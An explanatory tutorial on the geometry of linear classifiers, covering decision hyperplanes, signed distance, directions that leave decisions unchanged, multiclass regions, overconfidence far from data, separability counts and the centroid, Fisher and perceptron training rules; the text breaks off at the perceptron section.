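# How linear classifiers divide input space and which directions their decisions depend on

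## What a linear classifier computes

A linear classifier sorts inputs into classes by multiplying each feature of an input by a fixed weight, adding up the products and comparing the total with a threshold. In document sorting, a typical use, the features are word counts and the weighted total decides the category. Engineers in the late 1950s, following Frank Rosenblatt, called these classifiers perceptrons. According to the textbook section *Separating Hyperplanes*, perceptrons set the foundations for the neural network models of the 1980s.

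A linear classifier's weights define one direction in the space of possible inputs, and its decision depends only on how far an input lies along that direction.

### Inputs as vectors

A linear classifier takes a list of numbers as input, so to classify songs, images or people, someone first has to choose features to measure. MIT's *Linear classifiers* (2019), a set of course notes, suggests a person's height or the amount of bass in a song. Once the features have a fixed order, the measurements form a vector x = (x₁, x₂, …, x_d), which is a point in a space of d dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. The algebra below works the same way in 784 dimensions as in two.

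The weights form a vector too, w = (w₁, …, w_d). The dot product combines the two vectors into one number:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The length of a vector x, written ‖x‖, is the square root of x·x, which is Pythagoras' theorem in d dimensions. The dot product is related to length by the formula w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and x. Kun proves this with the law of cosines in a blog post on the dot product as a decision rule. The law of cosines, applied to the triangle with sides w, x and w − x, gives ‖w − x‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖x‖² − 2‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ. Multiplying out (w − x)·(w − x) gives ‖w‖² + ‖x‖² − 2w·x for the same square, so w·x must equal ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ.

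The dot product of two vectors is positive when the angle θ between them is smaller than 90 degrees, zero at exactly 90 and negative beyond. If n is a vector of length one, n·x equals ‖x‖ cos θ, which is the signed length of the projection of x onto n, the shadow that x casts on the line through n.

### Score, boundary and normal

The score of an input x is w·x + b, where b is a constant called the bias. Training on labelled examples sets w and b. With two classes, the classifier assigns the positive class when the score is above zero and the negative class when it is below. MIT's notes put a score of exactly zero in the negative class, while *Linear Discriminant Functions*, a textbook chapter, leaves that case undefined. With several classes, each class has its own score, and the classifier chooses the class with the highest score.

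The inputs with a score of zero make up the decision boundary. This boundary is a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension fewer than the input space, such as a line in a plane or a plane in three-dimensional space. It divides the input space into two half-spaces, one for each class.

The vector w is perpendicular to this boundary, as Duke University's *Linear Predictors, Part 1* (2022) proves. If p and q both lie on the boundary, then w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0. Subtracting one equation from the other gives w·(p − q) = 0. Any vector lying within the boundary joins two such points, so w is perpendicular to it. The direction of w is therefore called the normal. This assumes w is not the zero vector. If all the weights are zero, the score is b everywhere and there is no hyperplane. The normal points into the positive half-space because a step along w always raises the score.

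The bias b sets the boundary's position but not its orientation. If b = 0, the boundary passes through the origin. Some algorithms handle only this case, and *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the usual workaround, which is to append 1 to every input and b to the weights so that a single dot product gives the whole score. This complicates calculating distances, as the worked example below will show.

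### Splitting the input in two

Let n = w/‖w‖, the normal scaled to length one. Any input x is the sum of a part along the normal and a part at right angles to it:

x = x∥ + x⊥, where x∥ = (n·x)n and x⊥ = x − (n·x)n

To confirm the right angle, take the dot product of n with x⊥. It is n·x − (n·x)(n·n), and since n·n = 1 the result is zero. So w·x⊥ is zero as well, and the score becomes

w·x + b = w·x∥ + b = ‖w‖(n·x) + b

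The score depends only on the input's projection onto the normal to the decision boundary, so two inputs with the same projection get the same score, however far apart they are in perpendicular directions.

The distance formula follows directly. Points on the boundary have a score of zero, so their projection onto n is always −b/‖w‖. The projection of x is n·x. The gap between the two is

signed distance = n·x + b/‖w‖ = (w·x + b)/‖w‖

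A point's signed distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of w. The sign gives the side of the boundary, and the absolute value gives the shortest distance to it. The shortest path runs along the normal, because a line to any other boundary point also has a sideways component, which makes it longer by Pythagoras' theorem. Chugg and Jenkins (2023), in *Hyperplane Geometry in Machine Learning*, point out that "signed distance", though still commonly used, is a slightly loose name, since a distance cannot be negative and the quantity is strictly a difference between two projections.

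*Separating Hyperplanes* writes the same formula as the score divided by the length of its gradient. The gradient is the vector of rates at which the score changes as each feature changes. For a linear score, the gradient is w at every input, so one formula works for the whole space.

### A worked example

For w = (3, 4, 0), b = −10 and the input x = (2, 3, 7), the dot product is 6 + 12 + 0 = 18. The score is therefore 8, and the classifier assigns the input to the positive class. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the input is 8/5 = 1.6 from the boundary.

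The scaled normal is n = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of x onto it is 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, and the boundary sits at 10/5 = 2 along the same line, so the gap is again 1.6. Stepping back by 1.6 along n leads to the nearest boundary point:

(2, 3, 7) − 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.04, 1.72, 7)

Its score is 3.12 + 6.88 − 10 = 0, so it lies on the boundary. The point (2, 1, 7) is also on the boundary, but its distance from x is 2.

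The input x splits into x∥ = (2.16, 2.88, 0) and x⊥ = (−0.16, 0.12, 7). The first has length 3.6 and the second has length about 7.0, so most of this input, measured by length, doesn't affect the decision. The table shows how a few moves affect the score.

| Move from (2, 3, 7) | New input | Score | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3, 7) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Set the third coordinate to −500 | (2, 3, −500) | 8 | 1.6 |
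| Add (4, −3, 0) | (6, 0, 7) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Add ten times (4, −3, 0) | (42, −27, 7) | 8 | 1.6 |
| Raise the first coordinate by 1 | (3, 3, 7) | 11 | 2.2 |
| Raise the second coordinate by 1 | (2, 4, 7) | 12 | 2.4 |

Changing the third coordinate doesn't affect the score because its weight is zero. Moving along (4, −3, 0) doesn't affect the score either, even though changing either of the first two features alone would. The change in the first feature adds 3 × 4 = 12 to the score, and the change in the second subtracts 4 × 3 = 12. An ignored direction is one along which an input can move any distance without changing the decision. It need not line up with any ignored feature, so it can't be found just by listing which weights are nonzero.

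Duke University's *Linear Predictors, Part 2* (2021) gives a real example with the same structure. It uses data on 127 homes in one neighbourhood of Ames, Iowa, including each home's size, sale price and an assessor's judgement of whether its quality and condition are good. The trained classifier gives higher scores to larger homes and to more expensive ones. If one home is larger than another and its price is lower by the right amount, the two therefore get the same score and the same classification, even though the score depends on both features.

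Changing a feature's units, and its weight to match, changes an input's distance from the boundary but not the decision. If the first coordinate of x = (2, 3, 7) were measured in units ten times smaller, it would be 20 instead of 2. Changing its weight from 3 to 0.3 would keep the score at 8, but ‖w‖ would fall to about 4.01 and the distance would rise to about 1.99. Measuring distance from the boundary therefore assumes that one unit of a feature is equivalent to one unit of another, but in the homes example, square feet and thousands of dollars are not comparable units.

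Appending a 1 to the input also changes the computed distance, because the bias becomes part of the weight vector and adds to its length. In the example, the longer weight vector is (3, 4, 0, −10), with length √125, or about 11.2. Dividing the score by that length gives about 0.72 instead of 1.6. *Linear Discriminant Functions* notes that the distance in the enlarged space is never greater than the distance in the original space. The decision doesn't change, but the true distance is still the score divided by the length of the original w.

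### Rescaling the weights

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number multiplies every score by that number, but the boundary doesn't move, because inputs that scored zero still score zero. Distances from the boundary don't change either, because ‖w‖ is multiplied by the same number as the score. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Techniques used in Cybersecurity and Digital Forensics* (2025) gives the example of the weight vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4), which describe the same hyperplane but yield different dot products with the same input. Comparing the raw scores of two classifiers is therefore meaningless unless both are on a common scale. One remedy, used in Stanford University's *Margins and separating hyperplanes*, is to divide w and b by ‖w‖, so that w has length one. In the worked example, this gives w = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and b = −2, and the score of x is then its distance from the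 boundary, 1.6.

Rescaling w alone can move the boundary. Doubling w to (6, 8, 0) while keeping b at −10 moves the boundary closer to the origin, from 2 units away to 1.

In an example from Duke University, w = (1, √3) and b = 12, so ‖w‖ = 2 and the boundary is 6 units from the origin. The point (7, 7) has a signed distance of about 15.56 and the point (−7, −7) about −3.56. Flipping the signs of both w and b leaves the boundary in place but swaps the classes, so the distances become about −15.56 and 3.56. Flipping only one of them moves the boundary to the mirror position on the other side of the origin.

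The length of w does affect the classifier's reported confidence. Many linear classifiers pass the score s through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes 0.5, so the boundary doesn't move, and inputs at the same signed distance from it always get the same value. For the input (2, 3, 7), the score of 8 becomes 0.9997. Dividing w and b by 5 lowers this value to 0.83, and dividing them by 80 instead lowers it to 0.52, but the input's distance from the boundary and the decisions on all inputs stay the same.

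Duke University calls interpreting such a number as a probability "a bit of a stretch". The criticism is reasonable, because this interpretation assumes that a single number, the input's position along the normal, contains all the relevant information about the input. The particular shape of the logistic curve also needs justifying, and any justification beyond mathematical convenience requires assumptions about how the data are distributed.

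### Measuring changes and describing data

So far, distance has meant straight-line length, which is called the l2 norm. A norm is a rule for giving a vector a size, and there are several. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value. The change (1, −2, 2) has an l1 norm of 5, an l2 norm of 3 and an l-infinity norm of 2. In lecture slides, Chang treats the three as one family, computed by raising each absolute difference to the power k, adding the results and taking the k-th root. Setting k to 1 gives l1, setting it to 2 gives l2, and letting it grow without limit gives l-infinity.

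The choice of norm makes little difference with three coordinates but a large difference with many. If 1,000 pixels of an image each shift by 0.01, the change has an l-infinity norm of 0.01, an l2 norm of about 0.32 and an l1 norm of 10, so whether it counts as small depends on the norm.

We need two more quantities to describe a collection of inputs, the mean and the covariance matrix. The mean is the vector of feature averages. The covariance of two features measures whether they rise and fall together. It is the average, over all inputs, of the product of the two features' deviations from their means. For example, the inputs (1, 1), (1, 3), (3, 3) and (3, 5) have mean (2, 3). The products of deviations are 2, 0, 0 and 2, so the covariance is 1. It is positive because the second feature tends to be high when the first is. A feature's covariance with itself is its variance, which measures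 spread. Here the variance is 1 for the first feature and 2 for the second. The covariance matrix is the table of covariances for every pair of features, with the variances on the diagonal.

The same matrix also gives the variance of the scores. With weights (3, 4) and b = −10, the four inputs score −3, 5, 11 and 19, which have a variance of 65. We can get the same figure from the matrix without computing the scores: 3² × 1 + 2 × 3 × 4 × 1 + 4² × 2 = 65. The middle term comes from the covariance of the two features. If the second weight were −4 instead, that term would be negative and the variance would drop to 17.

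## Mapping the decision regions and the directions that never change the answer

The weights and biases of a trained linear classifier determine its decision on every possible input, so anyone who has them can map those decisions without running the classifier on any data.

A two-class linear classifier divides the input space into two half-spaces, one on each side of the boundary. Moving an input at right angles to the normal w doesn't change its class. There are d − 1 independent directions of this kind, and any d − 1 independent vectors whose dot product with w is zero can describe them, such as (4, −3, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the earlier example. Moving along any combination of these vectors also leaves the class unchanged. For 28 by 28 pixel images, the input space has 784 dimensions, and 783 independent directions have no effect on the decision.

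### Regions for several classes

With K classes, class k has its own weight vector w_k and bias b_k, which give it the score s_k = w_k·x + b_k. The highest score wins. Classes i and j tie where

(w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j) = 0

This equation has the same form as the two-class boundary. The tied inputs therefore form a hyperplane, its normal is w_i − w_j, and the distance formula carries over:

signed distance from x to the i–j hyperplane = (s_i − s_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖

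Project Rhea, a site with notes on a standard pattern-recognition textbook, gives this formula but adds that the boundary between two neighbouring regions is only part of the hyperplane. On the rest of it, classes i and j still have equal scores, but another class scores higher.

Ten classes have 45 of these hyperplanes, one for each pair, and some may not form part of any boundary between decision regions. A class can also have no region. If w₂ lies halfway between w₁ and w₃, and b₂ is lower than the average of b₁ and b₃, then s₂ is always lower than the average of s₁ and s₃, so it can never be the highest score.

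Every region is convex, meaning the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Linear Models for Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, gives a short proof. Suppose class k has the highest score at two points p and q. Any point on the line between them has the form λp + (1 − λ)q, with λ between 0 and 1. Scores are linear, so each class's score at that point is λ times its score at p plus (1 − λ) times its score at q. Class k has the highest score at both ends, so its weighted average is also the highest.

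For images, this means that if a linear classifier labels two photographs "cat", it also labels every weighted average of them "cat". Srihari notes in lecture slides that convexity limits a classifier's flexibility and accuracy, and that it suits classes whose members cluster around a single peak. A class with several clusters can also work, but only if no other class lies between them.

### At most K − 1 dimensions matter

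The decision depends on the gaps between scores, so only the differences between weight vectors matter. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs of classes, but all their differences can be built from the K − 1 differences with a reference class K, which are w₁ − w_K through w_{K−1} − w_K. Any other difference, w_i − w_j, is one of these minus another. Moving an input at right angles to all K − 1 of them changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. For a linear classifier that sorts 784-pixel images into ten digits, the decision therefore depends on at most 9 independent directions in input space, and at least 775 have no effect.

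The classifier may use fewer directions. If the weight vectors of all ten classes lie on one line, their differences all lie along that line's direction, and the regions are parallel slabs stacked along it.

Discriminant analysis, an older statistical method, offers a more visual way to derive the same bound. In its simplest form, it assigns an input to the class with the nearest centre. K centres lie in a flat space of at most K − 1 dimensions; three centres, for example, lie in a plane. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from an input to a centre is the squared distance from the input to its projection onto that space, plus the squared distance from the projection to the centre. The first part is the same for every centre, so, as *Reduced Rank Linear Discriminant Analysis* points out, it can be ignored when finding the nearest one.

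The same reasoning exposes a redundancy in the weights. Adding one vector a to every class's weights adds a·x to every score, which changes no gap and no decision. It doesn't change the reported confidence either. With several classes, the usual confidence formula is softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

confidence in class k = e^(s_k) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K))

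Adding the same vector a to every class's weights multiplies the numerator and denominator of softmax by the same factor, which cancels. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Softmax regression* describe two ways to remove this redundancy. One is to set one class's weights to zero and fit the rest. With two classes, this leaves one weight vector, w₁ − w₂, and softmax becomes the logistic function. The other is to penalize large weights during training, which selects one of the equivalent sets of weights.

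The whole mapping procedure for K classes then has four steps:

1. Subtract a reference class's weights from the weights of each other class.
2. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span these K − 1 differences. These are the directions that matter.
3. Treat every direction at right angles to all of them as ignored.
4. For a particular input, compute the scores and divide each gap by the length of the matching difference to get the distances to the rival hyperplanes.

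### A worked example with three classes

Take three classes with weights (2, 0, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (−1, −1, 1), and no biases. The input (1, 0.5, 9) gets these scores:

- class 1: 2 + 0 + 9 = 11
- class 2: 0 + 1 + 9 = 10
- class 3: −1 − 0.5 + 9 = 7.5

Class 1 has the highest score. The difference between the weights of classes 1 and 2 is (2, −2, 0), with length √8, so the hyperplane where their scores are equal is 1/√8 ≈ 0.354 from the input. The difference between the weights of classes 1 and 3 is (3, 1, 0), with length √10, so the hyperplane where their scores are equal is 3.5/√10 ≈ 1.107 from the input.

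The third feature has a weight of 1 in every class, so both weight differences have a zero in third place. Its value of 9 makes up most of each score, but changing it never changes the decision. The input has three dimensions and the decision depends on K − 1 = 2 directions, so the third feature's direction is the only one that has no effect.

| Input | Scores for classes 1, 2, 3 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
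| (1, 0.5, 9) | 11, 10, 7.5 | Class 1 |
| (1, 0.5, −200) | −198, −199, −201.5 | Class 1 |
| (0.75, 0.75, 9) | 10.5, 10.5, 7.5 | Classes 1 and 2 tie |
| (−0.05, 0.15, 9) | 8.9, 9.3, 8.9 | Class 2 |
| (0, 0, 9) | 9, 9, 9 | All tie |
| (−1, −1, 9) | 7, 7, 11 | Class 3 |

The fourth row shows why Project Rhea's qualification matters. It gives the point nearest to the original input where classes 1 and 3 tie, which is 1.107 away, but class 2 wins there. The nearest point on the edge of class 3's region is (0, 0, 9), which is 1.118 away. The distance formula gives a lower bound on the distance to a rival region, and the exact distance only for the nearest rival hyperplane.

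Without the third feature, the map is a plane divided into three wedges by rays from the origin along (1, 1), (1, −3) and (−3, 1). Putting the third feature back extends each wedge up and down without limit.

The redundancy also makes individual weights hard to interpret. Subtracting (0, 0, 1) from every class removes the third feature's weights. Subtracting class 3's vector from every class instead sets class 3's weights to zero and gives (3, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Among the equivalent versions, a penalty on squared weights is smallest for the one whose vectors add up to zero, in which class 1 has (5/3, −1/3, 0). Class 1's weight on the second feature is therefore 0, 1 or −1/3 in three classifiers that agree on every input. Its sign is meaningful only relative to the other classes' weights on that feature. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, a large weight on a feature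 needn't favour a class if another class's weight on it is larger.

### Why separate boundaries leave gaps

If a separate two-class classifier is trained for each class to tell its members from everything else, the resulting regions can overlap or leave gaps. Suppose class A's rule is x₁ > 1, class B's is x₂ > 1 and class C's is x₁ + x₂ < −1. The input (3, 2) satisfies the rules for both A and B, and (0.5, 0) satisfies none.

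*Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* describes a version with K − 1 classifiers, where an input that fails every test goes to the last class. Every input that fails all the tests now has a class, but some inputs still pass more than one test. Fetaya, Lucas and Andrews, in *CSC 411 Lecture 07*, also cover training one classifier for each pair of classes and taking a majority vote. However, pairwise preferences can be circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each class gets one vote and the result is a tie.

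One repair is to use the classifiers' scores as well as their yes-or-no answers, and MLweb's *One-versus-all decomposition method* requires each two-class classifier to output a score. In the example, the scores for A, B and C are x₁ − 1, x₂ − 1 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1. They are 2, 1 and −6 at (3, 2), and −0.5, −1 and −1.5 at (0.5, 0), so A has the highest score at both points. Choosing the class with the highest score gives every input a single class, except on the boundaries.

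The weakness of this repair is that separately trained scores have no common scale. Tripling B's weights and bias doesn't move B's boundary, but it raises B's score at (3, 2) from 1 to 3, so the classifier assigns that input to B. Training all K score functions together, with the highest score winning, sets their relative scales. It also rules out cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, because s_A > s_B and s_B > s_C imply s_A > s_C.

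### The swap test

One can check the two-class map directly by giving one input the score of another while changing it as little as possible. Let u be the unit normal, and take two inputs x and x'. Form

x' + ((x − x')·u)u

This input combines the part of x along the normal with the part of x' perpendicular to the normal, so its score equals that of x.

Let w = (3, 4, 0) and b = −10. The input x = (2, 3, 7) scores 8, and x' = (0, 1, −5) scores −6. The unit normal is u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the two inputs' positions along u differ by (x − x')·u = 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8. Swapping the position of x' along u for that of x gives (1.68, 3.24, −5), which scores 5.04 + 12.96 − 10 = 8. This moves x' by only 2.8, although the original inputs are 12.3 apart. Setting the position along u to zero, instead of copying it from another input, is a common way to remove a direction from a language model's activations.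 With K classes, the swap replaces up to K − 1 coordinates instead of one.

In high dimensions, the swap usually leaves almost all of x' in place, because one direction is a small part of the space. A unit vector r drawn uniformly at random has squared coordinates that add up to 1. By symmetry, each squared coordinate has the same average, 1/d. This holds for any choice of perpendicular axes, including one whose first axis points along the normal u, so a random direction has on average 1/d of its squared length along the normal.

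When a 784-pixel image is changed in a random direction, an average of 1/784 of the change's squared length lies along the normal, so the typical shift along the normal is about 1/28, or 3.6%, of the change's length. For an image 1.6 units from the boundary, a random change would have to be about 45 units long for its typical shift along the normal to equal that distance. Tanay and Griffin (2016) use this fact in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* to explain how images can lie close to a boundary and still withstand random noise. With ten classes, the dimensions that affect the decision contain on average at most 9/784 of the squared length, or about 1.1%.

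Two real images that a classifier puts in different classes must differ along the normal, and training chooses the normal partly to separate the classes. The component of their difference along the normal therefore tends to be more than 1/28 of the distance between them, the typical fraction for a random difference.

Li and Short (2024), in *Null Space Properties of Neural Networks with Applications to Image Steganography*, ran a test similar to the swap test on handwritten digits. They used a small neural network whose first step is linear and computes 32 weighted sums of the 784 pixels. A change to the image that leaves all 32 sums the same doesn't affect the output, so the network has 752 ignored dimensions. Li and Short combined the ignored part of one digit image with the used part of another. In the examples they show, the picture looks like the first digit, but the network classifies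 it as the second with high confidence. The picture looks like the first digit partly because they reduced the used part to a fifth of its strength, after training the network to recognise digits that faint.

### Confidence far from the data

A linear classifier's confidence grows as an input moves away from the decision boundary, whether or not there is training data nearby. Scaling an input x by α changes its two-class score to α(w·x) + b. Unless w·x is zero, this score goes to plus or minus infinity as α grows, so the predicted class's logistic probability approaches 1.

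The same happens with several classes. In the three-class example, softmax gives the input (1, 0.5, 9) a confidence of 0.715 in class 1. Doubling the input raises this to 0.880, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 0.99995. Multiplying by ten makes the gaps between the scores ten times as large, but it doesn't make the input any more typical of class 1.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for neural networks that are linear within each of finitely many regions. A linear classifier is the case with one region. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, provided no two classes have identical weights. If the two highest-scoring classes had identical weights, the gap between their scores would stay constant, and the classifier's confidence in either would not approach 100%.

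This is a problem for anyone who wants to use low confidence as a warning, for instance to send doubtful medical cases to a doctor. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs will accept these inputs. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't solve the problem. With a constant of 10, the input only has to move about ten times as far to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image can't move outward forever.

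Confidence also doesn't indicate when an input has moved far from the training data in an ignored direction, because it stays the same. Changing the third feature of (1, 0.5, 9) from 9 to a million leaves the confidence at 0.715, even if no training input had a third feature above 10.

The cause is the linear score. Hein and colleagues contrast it with radial basis function networks, which build each class's score from bumps centred on the training points. Far from these points every bump approaches zero, so the scores converge and each of the K classes gets a confidence near 1/K. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class whose score dominates the original ones far from the data. An extra class with a linear score couldn't do that in every direction, because if its score grows faster than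 another class's along x, it grows more slowly along −x.

### What flat boundaries cannot separate

No linear classifier can separate some classes, however it is trained. The standard example is exclusive-or, where two inputs are each 0 or 1 and the answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. The "yes" points are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the "no" points are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (0.5, 0.5). If a linear classifier got all four points right, that midpoint would lie in both decision regions, because each region is convex. This is impossible, since the regions don't overlap.

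Of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules on two binary inputs, exclusive-or and its opposite are the only ones that a linear classifier can't represent. With four inputs, it can represent only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible rules, or about 3%, and with five it can represent about 0.002%. Most of the possible rules are arbitrary lists of answers that no one would want to learn, so the limitation is less serious in practice than these percentages suggest.

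The usual remedy is to add features. *Pattern Classification* (Duda, Hart and Stork, 2001) illustrates how adding the product x₁x₂ as a third feature lets a flat boundary in three dimensions produce a curved one in the original two. For exclusive-or, the score x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ − 0.5 is 0.5 at both "yes" points and −0.5 at both "no" points. The classifier is still linear in its three features, so the geometry above holds in the three-dimensional space, but it no longer holds for the original inputs. A direction that doesn't affect the score in the larger space may be impossible to follow by changing x₁ and x₂, because the third feature must equal their product.

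### Ignored or irrelevant

Training a linear classifier with logistic regression on equal numbers of each of the four exclusive-or points gives optimal weights that are all zero. The classifier then ignores both features, even though together they fully determine the label. So the fact that a classifier ignores a feature is no evidence that the feature is irrelevant to the task.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) make the distinction precise by introducing an oracle, a source of correct answers such as a human judge. They call a change to an input semantic if it changes the oracle's answer and a nuisance if it doesn't. A classifier can err by responding to nuisance changes or by failing to respond to semantic ones. Deep networks make the second error too. Jacobsen and colleagues found images with entirely different content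 for which a network produced identical scores across all 1,000 classes.

Sometimes the directions a linear classifier ignores are the ones irrelevant to the task. Tanay and Griffin generated images of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black for one class and white for the other. They trained a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, on 5,000 images of each class. Its weights were near zero on the left half and near one on the right, so its decisions depended almost entirely on the half that distinguished the classes.

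Training doesn't guarantee that a linear classifier ignores uninformative directions. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (2026) analyses inputs made of a signal plus random noise at right angles to it. The noise carries no information about the class, but the weights that minimise the training loss can still have a component along it. If the noise becomes ten times smaller, that component of the weights becomes ten times larger, so the noise contributes as much to the scores as before.

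The weights alone are enough to find the ignored directions, but finding the irrelevant ones takes an oracle. The swap test can compare the two by replacing the ignored part of one input with that of another and asking a person to classify the result. If the person's answer changes while the classifier's stays the same, the ignored part contained something relevant. In Li and Short's pictures, for example, a human viewer reads one digit from the dimensions that the network discards.

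## How training chooses the normal

If a hyperplane separates two classes of training examples with a gap on each side, a slightly rotated copy of it separates them too. The examples alone therefore don't determine the normal, and different training rules produce different normals from the same data. The choice of rule affects both the accuracy on new inputs and how close those inputs lie to the boundary.

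### How often a hyperplane can separate the labels

There are 2ⁿ ways to divide n labelled points between two classes. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a count of how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin can separate in d dimensions:

C(n, d) = 2 Σ_{k=0}^{d−1} binom(n−1, k)

Here binom(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n − 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that in any group of d or fewer points, no point is a weighted sum of the others.

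Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Take a separable labelling of n points and add one more point. If some separating hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, tipping it slightly puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. If none does, it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings extend in two ways. This gives

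C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

and applying it repeatedly, starting from C(1, d) = 2, leads to the formula.

Dividing the count by 2ⁿ gives the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can separate, which equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. If n is at most d, this probability is 1, so a hyperplane can separate every labelling. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, and exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times, so the probability is one half.

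In high dimensions, the fraction of labellings that a hyperplane can separate drops sharply around n = 2d, where n is the number of points and d is the number of adjustable parameters. A classifier for 784-pixel images has 785 parameters, counting the bias, so the drop is centred on 1,570 images. If the images are in general position, a hyperplane can separate more than 99.999% of the labellings of 1,400 images but fewer than 0.1% of the labellings of 1,700.

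For two binary inputs and a bias, the formula gives C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, which is all 16 rules except exclusive-or and its opposite. For four binary inputs, it gives 3,882, but the true count is 1,882. The 16 points are not in general position because many of them share hyperplanes, and *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that the true count is lower than the formula's in that case.

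When d is at least n, the n inputs can be linearly independent. If they are, then for any choice of n scores, some w produces them, including positive scores for one class and negative scores for the other. A linear classifier can therefore separate the training data even when the labels are random, so separating it is no evidence that the classifier has found a real pattern. This becomes important when the inputs are a language model's activations.

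Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked how often the training labels determine the class of a new input. He called an input ambiguous if some separating hyperplanes put it in one class and others put it in the other. For four points in a plane, 8 of the 14 separable labellings leave a fifth point ambiguous. For a classifier with 785 adjustable numbers and ten times as many examples, about 11% of the separable labellings leave a new input ambiguous. These figures treat all separable labellings as equally likely. Cover noted that his analysis ignores that real classes cluster and that training algorithms tend to place the boundary midway between them. Clustering should make ambiguous inputs rarer, but the class assigned to an ambiguous input still depends on the training rule.

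### The normal that joins the class averages

The nearest-centroid rule puts the boundary halfway between the two class averages. The boundary's normal is the class-mean difference δ, the vector from the average negative input to the average positive one.

This normal keeps the training data as far from the boundary as possible on average. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, derive this for classes of equal size. Count an input's distance from the boundary as positive if the classifier gets it right and negative if it gets it wrong. Let u be the unit normal. The average distance is then half of u·(average positive input) minus half of u·(average negative input), and the bias cancels. What remains is ½u·δ, or

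mean distance = ½‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the tilting angle, the angle between the normal and the class-mean difference. The mean distance is largest at θ = 0, which is the nearest-centroid normal, and falls to zero as θ approaches 90 degrees.

The nearest-centroid rule ignores how the inputs in each class spread around their average. If the classes overlap heavily along δ, another direction may separate them better.

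### Fisher's linear discriminant

The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed choosing the direction along which the class averages are far apart relative to the spread within each class. For weights w, the average scores of the two classes differ by w·δ. If Σ is the covariance matrix within each class, the scores in a class have variance w·Σw. Fisher's rule maximises

J(w) = (w·δ)² / (w·Σw)

At the maximum, the gradient of J is zero. By the quotient rule, this means that

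(w·Σw) δ = (w·δ) Σw

Both expressions in brackets are ordinary numbers, so Σw must be a multiple of δ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of Σ gives the solution, whose length is arbitrary:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

If the features are uncorrelated, each weight is the difference in that feature's class averages divided by its variance. A feature whose averages differ only slightly can therefore have a large weight if its variance is very low. Correlations between features complicate this relationship and make the learned weights harder to interpret.

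Suppose two classes are equally common and have Gaussian inputs. Their means differ by (2, 0.2), and their shared covariance matrix is diagonal with variances 1 and 0.01. The threshold is halfway between their average scores.

The centroid rule uses w = (2, 0.2). The average scores of the two classes differ by 4.04, and the scores in each class have a standard deviation of 2.0001. The threshold is midway between the averages, so each average is 2.02/2.0001 = 1.01 standard deviations from it. With Gaussian scores, 84% of each class falls on the correct side. In input space, each class mean is 2.02/‖w‖ = 1.005 from the boundary.

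Fisher's rule divides by the variances and uses w = (2, 20). The average scores now differ by 8 and the standard deviation is √8, so each class average is 1.414 standard deviations from the threshold and the accuracy is 92%. But the length of w is about 20.1, so the mean distance is only 4/20.1 = 0.199. The tilting angle is 78.6°, so the formula above gives the same distance, 1.005 × cos 78.6° = 0.199.

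Fisher's rule cuts the error rate from 16% to 8% and brings the average input about five times closer to the boundary. Under Fisher's rule, lowering the second feature by 0.2 moves the average positive input onto the boundary, compared with 10.1 under the centroid rule.

The gap between the two rules depends on the units. If the second feature were measured in units ten times smaller, the class-mean difference would be (2, 2) and both variances would be 1. The two rules would then choose the same normal and both would be 92% accurate. The centroid rule's decisions can change with the units, while Fisher's rule makes the same decisions in any units because dividing by the variance compensates for the change.

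Fisher's rule needs an invertible estimate of Σ. When there are fewer training examples than features, the data don't vary in some directions, so the estimate is not invertible.

### The perceptron

The perceptron rule goes through the training examples one at a time and changes the weights only after a mistake. Each example has a label y, which is 1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. If the classifier misclassifies an example x, the rule adds yx to the weights and y to the bias.

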